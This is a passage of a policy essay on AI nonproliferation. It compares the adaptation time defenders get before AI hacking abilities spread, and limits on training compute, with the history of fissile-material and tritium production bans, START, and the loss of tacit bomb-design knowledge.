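### Preparing before an ability spreads

If nobody can recall an ability after it spreads, the time before it does is valuable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. After one developer reaches a new level of ability, the cost for others to reach it falls quickly. Stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner recommends using the limited time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread to prepare.

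*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society can prepare for harmful uses of AI by making them less likely, defending against them, or repairing the damage afterward. Against hacking, this could mean prosecuting the illegal resellers, patching software, and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. None of these measures requires knowing who has a copy of the model.

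In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capability. That may slow some attackers, but it also makes resilience harder to build, since hospitals and local governments have to change before they are any safer.

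*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists early help for defenders among the alternatives to a halt. Scher and colleagues reject all of them as substitutes because they think only a halt is acceptable while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Early help may also fail against less extreme dangers, if some uses of AI favor attackers so strongly that even a few years of warning would not let defenders keep up.

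Biology is probably the clearest example. A software company can send a finished patch to millions of computers in a day at almost no cost. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and health workers then had to give people the doses one at a time. Early warning could still lead to spending on better ventilation, stockpiles and screening of DNA orders, but these take years to put in place.

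Even in hacking, AI may help attackers more than defenders in the short term. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects this because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders also can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake and crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't give an agent the same freedom on its own network.

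Open models also help defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues this in The Next Web's article, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can.

Firefox gives some support to each side. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, a capable team and the money to use them, and it fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in a month. This adaptation removed hundreds of old weaknesses, whatever model an attacker uses. But a public model still broke six consecutive versions of Firefox that autumn, and Mozilla had not yet closed the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. Many other organizations have older software and far fewer engineers.

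The head start was also too short for much open-source software, judging by the 75 patches in May. The Linux project's thousand patches in a month suggest that the pace had improved greatly by autumn. No publicly known catastrophe occurred in the first months after GLM-5.3's release. That makes preparation look worthwhile for hacking, but it doesn't show that five months would be enough to prepare for a more dangerous ability.

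### Whether an input limit buys more time

An input limit could lengthen the interval by making it harder for a second developer to match the first. Suppose that matching a restricted model takes R times as much computation as the limit allows, and that better methods cut the required amount by a factor of g each year. The wait is then

years until a legal training run is enough = log R ÷ log g

For a model that needs ten times the permitted computation, the wait is 2.1 years at the slowest rate Barnett cites and less than seven months at the fastest. The longer wait would be several times the interval seen in 2026, but the shorter one would hardly exceed it. A ban on research into more efficient training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would lengthen the wait by lowering g. All of this assumes that nobody steals the restricted model or trains another on its answers.

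A limit that applied only to new base models would have failed to delay GLM-5.3, provided that its base model existed before the limit took effect. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI said that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all the gains came from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company used AI agents to build practice tasks and a separate AI grader to check that each task was solvable and then score the model's attempts.

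The MIRI draft's separate cap on post-training might have delayed Z.AI's model. DeepSeek-R1's post-training was already near that cap in early 2025, and Z.AI describes its own post-training as scaled up, so it could well have exceeded the cap. Inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of noticing, because a company of Z.AI's size trains in large data centers.

Limits on chips would do little to stop people from using the model once they had it. A programmer writing as jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that hardware for GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of the model, costs $5,000 to $15,000. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves uninspected costs at least 30 times as much. A chip shortage could hurt defenders more than attackers. If it raised the price of computation tenfold, one of the Firefox attacks would cost $10,000, which many criminal groups could afford, while Glasswing's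 $100 million would pay for only a tenth as much work finding and fixing flaws.

A limit that began in December 2026 would also be too late to keep GLM-5.3's abilities from spreading, but it could still delay the spread of newer ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on December 1 the NCSC announced that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If only closed models can do this so far, as the usual lag would suggest, a limit on training might delay public models with the same ability by more than six or seven months.

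The extra time could help software security a good deal. While attackers' models stayed about the same, each flaw that defenders repaired would leave those models one fewer to exploit, and defenders could check new code with the best restricted models before releasing it. The benefit would be much smaller for old hospital equipment and industrial machines whose manufacturers no longer supply patches. Owners would have to replace this equipment or disconnect it from the internet, and a limit on AI training would only give them more time to do so.

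## Fissile material and tritium, two production limits compared

Diplomats have argued since the 1950s about how a ban on producing the materials for nuclear weapons would affect the weapons that already exist. Only large plants can make these materials, so such a ban limits an input, much like a ban on making AI chips. One proposal covers plutonium and enriched uranium, which last for many thousands of years. Another would have covered tritium, a gas that decays by half about every twelve years. Neither ban has taken effect, but the United States and Russia have still retired most of their Cold War warheads.

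### The treaty that left stocks open

The core of a bomb is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and weapon makers usually enrich it to about 90 percent. They make plutonium in reactors and separate it chemically from the used fuel.

American negotiators pressed for an international halt to this production from 1957 to 1970. According to a Washington Post report, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, 1989), the Soviet Union refused, noting that the United States already had a much larger stockpile. The United States lost interest once missiles, bombers and submarines could be counted by satellite, because governments could then limit those directly. By the 1980s new missiles were getting smaller, more mobile and harder to spot. *Stopping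 the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Albright, Levi and von Hippel, 1985) revived the case for a production halt, arguing that it would be easy to verify.

The UN General Assembly endorsed a treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms that everyone could accept. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out a mandate to negotiate a verifiable ban on "the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons". Some delegations took this to mean only future production, while others wanted to include existing material or rules for managing it. Shannon got agreement by recording that the mandate did not stop any delegation from raising these subjects.

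Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt had held out for a mandate that mentioned existing stocks, while the five recognized nuclear powers and India insisted that it cover only future production, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the word "cut-off" in the treaty's usual name, the fissile material cut-off treaty, raises the question of whether the ban would cover existing stocks.

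The conference set up a negotiating committee in 1998, but its chairman served for only three weeks and the members could not agree to reconvene it, the Acronym Institute reported. In 2004 the Bush administration concluded that nobody could realistically verify the treaty.

Since 2009 Pakistan has done the most to block the talks. It argues that India has more material, and that a ban on new production alone would make India's lead permanent. Pakistan also objects to a 2008 exemption from the rules of international nuclear trade, which lets India import uranium for its power stations and keep more of its own for weapons. Pakistan's refusal is self-interested, since it is still producing material, but it is right that a ban that ignores stocks favors whoever built up the most before it began.

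### How little a halt would remove

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives estimates for the beginning of 2025. (IPFM is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.)

| Material | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | about 1,100 tonnes | 140 tonnes | about 1,240 tonnes |
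| Separated plutonium | about 140 tonnes | 430 tonnes | about 570 tonnes |

Russia and the United States own about 90 percent of the plutonium available for weapons. At 4 kilograms per warhead, a common rule of thumb, 140 tonnes would be enough for 35,000 warheads, nearly three times as many as exist.

A production ban would not reduce these figures within any period that matters to a government. For a radioactive material,

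fraction left after t years = 2^(−t ÷ h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Fifty years after a ban, 99.86 percent of it would remain, so the 140 tonnes would have lost roughly 200 kilograms. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

Most states with large stocks of fissile material no longer need to produce more. IPFM lists India, Pakistan and Israel as still making material for military use and North Korea as able to. Each of the four has less than a tonne of plutonium available for weapons. In 1989, US Energy Department officials acknowledged to Smith that their storage sites and outmoded weapons held enough plutonium for thousands of new bombs. France now says it will make any new warheads it needs with material from those it retired in the 1990s. Dismantling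 a weapon therefore doesn't reduce the stock of fissile material unless someone also disposes of the material.

A ban would still cap the growing arsenals in South Asia, and it would keep states from replacing the old material they destroy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side reuse the plutonium and tritium from the missiles' warheads. Reagan administration officials defended the treaty by arguing that destroying warheads made little sense while both sides could produce replacements.

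### Tritium and the built-in deadline

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. In a modern warhead, the first stage of the explosion heats a small amount of tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, until they fuse. The fusion releases a burst of neutrons that splits much more of the plutonium or uranium, increasing the yield. Every US thermonuclear warhead needs tritium, according to *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program* (Rowberg, 2001), a report for Congress. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so technicians have to replace it regularly.

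In 1981, Alfred Peaslee, a former group leader at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that a halt in tritium production would disable half of the tritium-dependent stockpile in about a decade. He expected this to please people who wanted disarmament at any price. J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, proposed such a halt in *Science* in September 1988 with Thomas Davis, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal, as Loy (2024) recounts in *Tritium Matters*. Under their plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making tritium and reduce their arsenals at the rate it decays. Mark called this a "built-in deadline" for arms negotiators.

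The effect would not have been that warheads stopped working one at a time. The gas decays in all of them at once, so a government that made no new tritium would have to retire some warheads and use their gas to refill the rest. With a half-life of 12.3 years, the number it could keep fully supplied would be

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t ÷ 12.3)

The Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable* puts the 1989 US stockpile at about 22,000 weapons. If every weapon needed the same amount of tritium, and there was no reserve or new production, the United States could have supplied 11,000 weapons after 12.3 years and 5,500 after 24.6 years. Less than a tenth of a percent of the plutonium would have decayed in those 24.6 years.

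In practice, the government could have delayed the first cuts by a few years, though not indefinitely. It had a tritium reserve that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated would last at least two years. Independent experts told the newspaper that the government could also partially refill warheads, which would be enough for two or three years.

The plan had opponents on both sides of the nuclear debate. A June 1988 Energy Department memo called it "a dangerously simplistic idea that threatens US security" and pointed out that international inspectors had no methods for monitoring tritium. Linton Brooks, of the National Security Council staff, dismissed it as "a technical solution to a political problem". Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory expected a country that cheated to design warheads that used little or no tritium, or to make the gas secretly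 in power-station or ship reactors. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists supported a ban on plutonium production but opposed this plan because it might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally.

### Fifteen years without new tritium

The United States stopped making tritium anyway, though not by choice. In June 1988 the Energy Department shut down the K reactor in South Carolina, its last source of tritium for weapons, after radioactive leaks and breaches of procedure. It tried for four years to restart the reactor but failed, according to Physics Today's *As Arms Race Ends, DOE Pulls Plug on Tritium Production*. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept making tritium.

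The United States decided to cut its nuclear stockpile before tritium decay could force it to, so this case doesn't show whether a shortage can make a government disarm. It might have if the Cold War had continued. In September 1991 President Bush announced a large cut in the stockpile, and the Department of Energy postponed building new production plants as a result. By August 1993 the government planned to reduce the stockpile to about 75 percent below its 1988 level, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993). Decay alone would have taken until about 2013 to remove that share of the tritium.

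The retired warheads supplied the tritium for the remaining ones. Rowberg reports that the United States would need new tritium by 2005 to keep the stockpile allowed by the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and by 2011 to keep the smaller one allowed by START II. About 38 percent of the 1988 tritium would have been left in 2005 and 27 percent in 2011, by the formula above, so the official dates follow the decay curve fairly closely. Arms cuts reduced the need for tritium, though, and were not forced by a shortage of it.

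The experience also supported one of Livermore's objections. The Energy Department eventually turned to commercial power reactors in Tennessee. In a trial that ended in 1999, 32 special rods in one of them produced 29 grams of tritium while the plant kept generating electricity. The United States relied on recycled tritium until 2003, when the power reactors began regular production. An arsenal of the size START allowed needs only about 3 kilograms of new tritium a year, so inspectors enforcing a ban would have had to watch every suitable power reactor.

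The German researchers Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) tried to revive the idea in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*. They proposed an international system to monitor every civilian plant that makes or handles tritium, partly to restrict fresh supplies for existing arsenals. No government has built such a system. The proposed fissile material treaty would not cover tritium either, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, even though tritium is the one important bomb ingredient whose stock would shrink by itself.

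### Missiles on the ground, uranium on a scale

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991. The treaty, from which the MIRI draft borrows some of its inspection methods, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under its own counting rules. It applied to existing weapons because it specified how to destroy the equipment that carried them. Crews blew up missile silos or dug them out of the ground. They cut bombers into pieces that would be hard to rejoin and left them in the open for the other side's satellites to photograph. Each country could also send inspectors to the other. Both had met the limits by December 2001.

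START inspectors never saw what happened to the warheads. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT in Russia, calls this a serious drawback of the agreements. A state could scrap a missile and store its warhead, and many warheads were kept this way. The agreements still worked because a warhead is much less of a threat without a missile or bomber, and because a silo is too big to hide. New START, the last of these agreements, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Its expiry also ended the public release of treaty data on deployed weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

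A commercial deal dealt with some of the material from the warheads. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants turned the metal into a gas and mixed it with uranium containing about 1.5 percent uranium-235, until the blend was weak enough for power stations. If the weapons uranium was 90 percent uranium-235 and the finished fuel 4.4 percent, the amount of fuel would be

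500 × (90 − 1.5) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 15,300 tonnes

The actual total was about 14,500 tonnes because the enrichment varied. American monitors at the Russian plants measured the uranium as it flowed through the blending pipes. American power stations bought the fuel, which supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the next twenty years. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

To make bombs from this reactor fuel, a country would have to enrich it again in a large plant, and once a reactor has burned the fuel, little of the uranium-235 is left. All else equal, the world would have about 1,740 tonnes of highly enriched uranium today without the purchase, instead of 1,240. The United States didn't need a complete list of Russia's uranium, because the purchase would have removed the 500 tonnes even if Russia had kept a secret store. Russia also had a reason to cooperate, because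 it badly needed the money.

Plutonium has no comparable market, and the parallel effort to get rid of it has failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes. Russia suspended its part in 2016. The United States ended its disposal program in May 2025 and offered the surplus plutonium to industry, IPFM reports. Russia formally left the agreement that October.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

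In a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that designing a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words, like riding a bicycle. They had interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at American weapons laboratories. If the designers retire without training successors, that part of the knowledge is lost. The article therefore challenged the common claim that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist.

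Mackenzie and Spinardi's history of the first bombs supports this. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy once the plutonium was ready. The laboratory was first planned for about 40 people but ended up with a technical staff of around 3,000, who struggled with problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's research. Some of the Soviet and British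 delay came from having to produce plutonium, so these times overstate how long it took to acquire the skills alone.

A testing moratorium that began in 1958 hinted at how skill might fade. Some senior designers left, and the younger ones came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effect of tritium decay on a warhead. By 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

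MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their argument. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would know that it could work, which the first designers did not, and could hire people with related skills from reactor design or conventional explosives. They might also settle for a crude device. Theodore Taylor, another former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that someone with stolen fissile material could build one with ordinary tools and kitchen bowls, though nobody is known to have tried. Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis that put greater weight on the skills a terrorist group would lack.

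The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, gives critics strong evidence that the physics of a bomb can be recovered. The Livermore laboratory hired young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public information. Their design was credible, but they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, the jobs that had surprised the scientists at Los Alamos.

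The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the world cannot unlearn how to make the bomb. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, allows that this may be true but thinks relearning the work after a long absence could be terribly hard, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*. Both can be right if fading skill slows rearmament without making it impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that make disarmament harder to reverse. The delay would be longest if the fissile material were gone too, since a new production plant would take time to build and might be visible from outside.

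### Weights compared with plutonium, uranium and tritium

Model weights, like plutonium, do not diminish with waiting, so a ban on large training runs would leave existing models intact, just as a cut-off treaty would leave existing plutonium. A country with weaker models could object that the ban makes its rivals' lead permanent, as Pakistan does about the treaty. This objection would apply mainly to closed models, since any country can download open ones such as Kimi K3.

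The uranium purchase has no good equivalent for model weights. Russia gave up the 500 tonnes it sold, but a developer could sell its model to a government and keep a copy. Destroying part of a uranium stock reduces the danger roughly in proportion, even if the seller has hidden some, whereas a single hidden copy of the weights is as useful as all the destroyed copies together.

Data centers are much more like missile silos. Satellites can find them, and inspectors could watch a crew remove and crush the chips. A model is hard to use without chips, just as a warhead is hard to use without its launcher. The comparison is weaker for small installations, because sixteen chips fit in a couple of cabinets.

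Chips also wear out, so a complete halt in making them would affect existing models somewhat as a tritium ban would have affected warheads. The MIRI draft does not require such a halt. Nobody knows how long AI chips would last if their owners could not replace them. Companies usually retire chips after several years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so retirement age is a poor guide to when the old ones would fail. If, for illustration, a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, half would be left after 6.6 years and a quarter after 13. The total amount of work AI systems could do would then fall about twice as fast as the supply of tritium.

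A group that needed only one copy of a model would run short of chips much later. At the same failure rate, a group that started with 1,000 chips would still have 16 working after 39 years. It could repair machines with parts from broken ones, as the United States moved tritium from retired warheads to active ones. It could also compress the model or switch to a smaller one, much as Livermore expected weapon designers to get by with less tritium.

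Advanced chips would be harder to produce secretly than tritium. A nuclear power station can make tritium while generating electricity, but a factory for advanced chips needs lithography machines that only one company makes. Ordinary servers are a bigger gap in the halt than secret production. They can run large models, though slowly, and people could keep replacing them unless the halt also covered their processors and memory.

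Loss of expertise would have little effect on existing models. A bomb designer's judgment is lost when the designer dies, but a model's abilities are stored in its weights and copied with them, even though nobody can write out the rules the model follows. Running a model takes some expertise, but the software's makers publish instructions. Training a new frontier model takes much more expertise, and after a twenty-year halt many of the people who had done it would have retired. Their successors would have the published papers and code, and could ask the old models for help.
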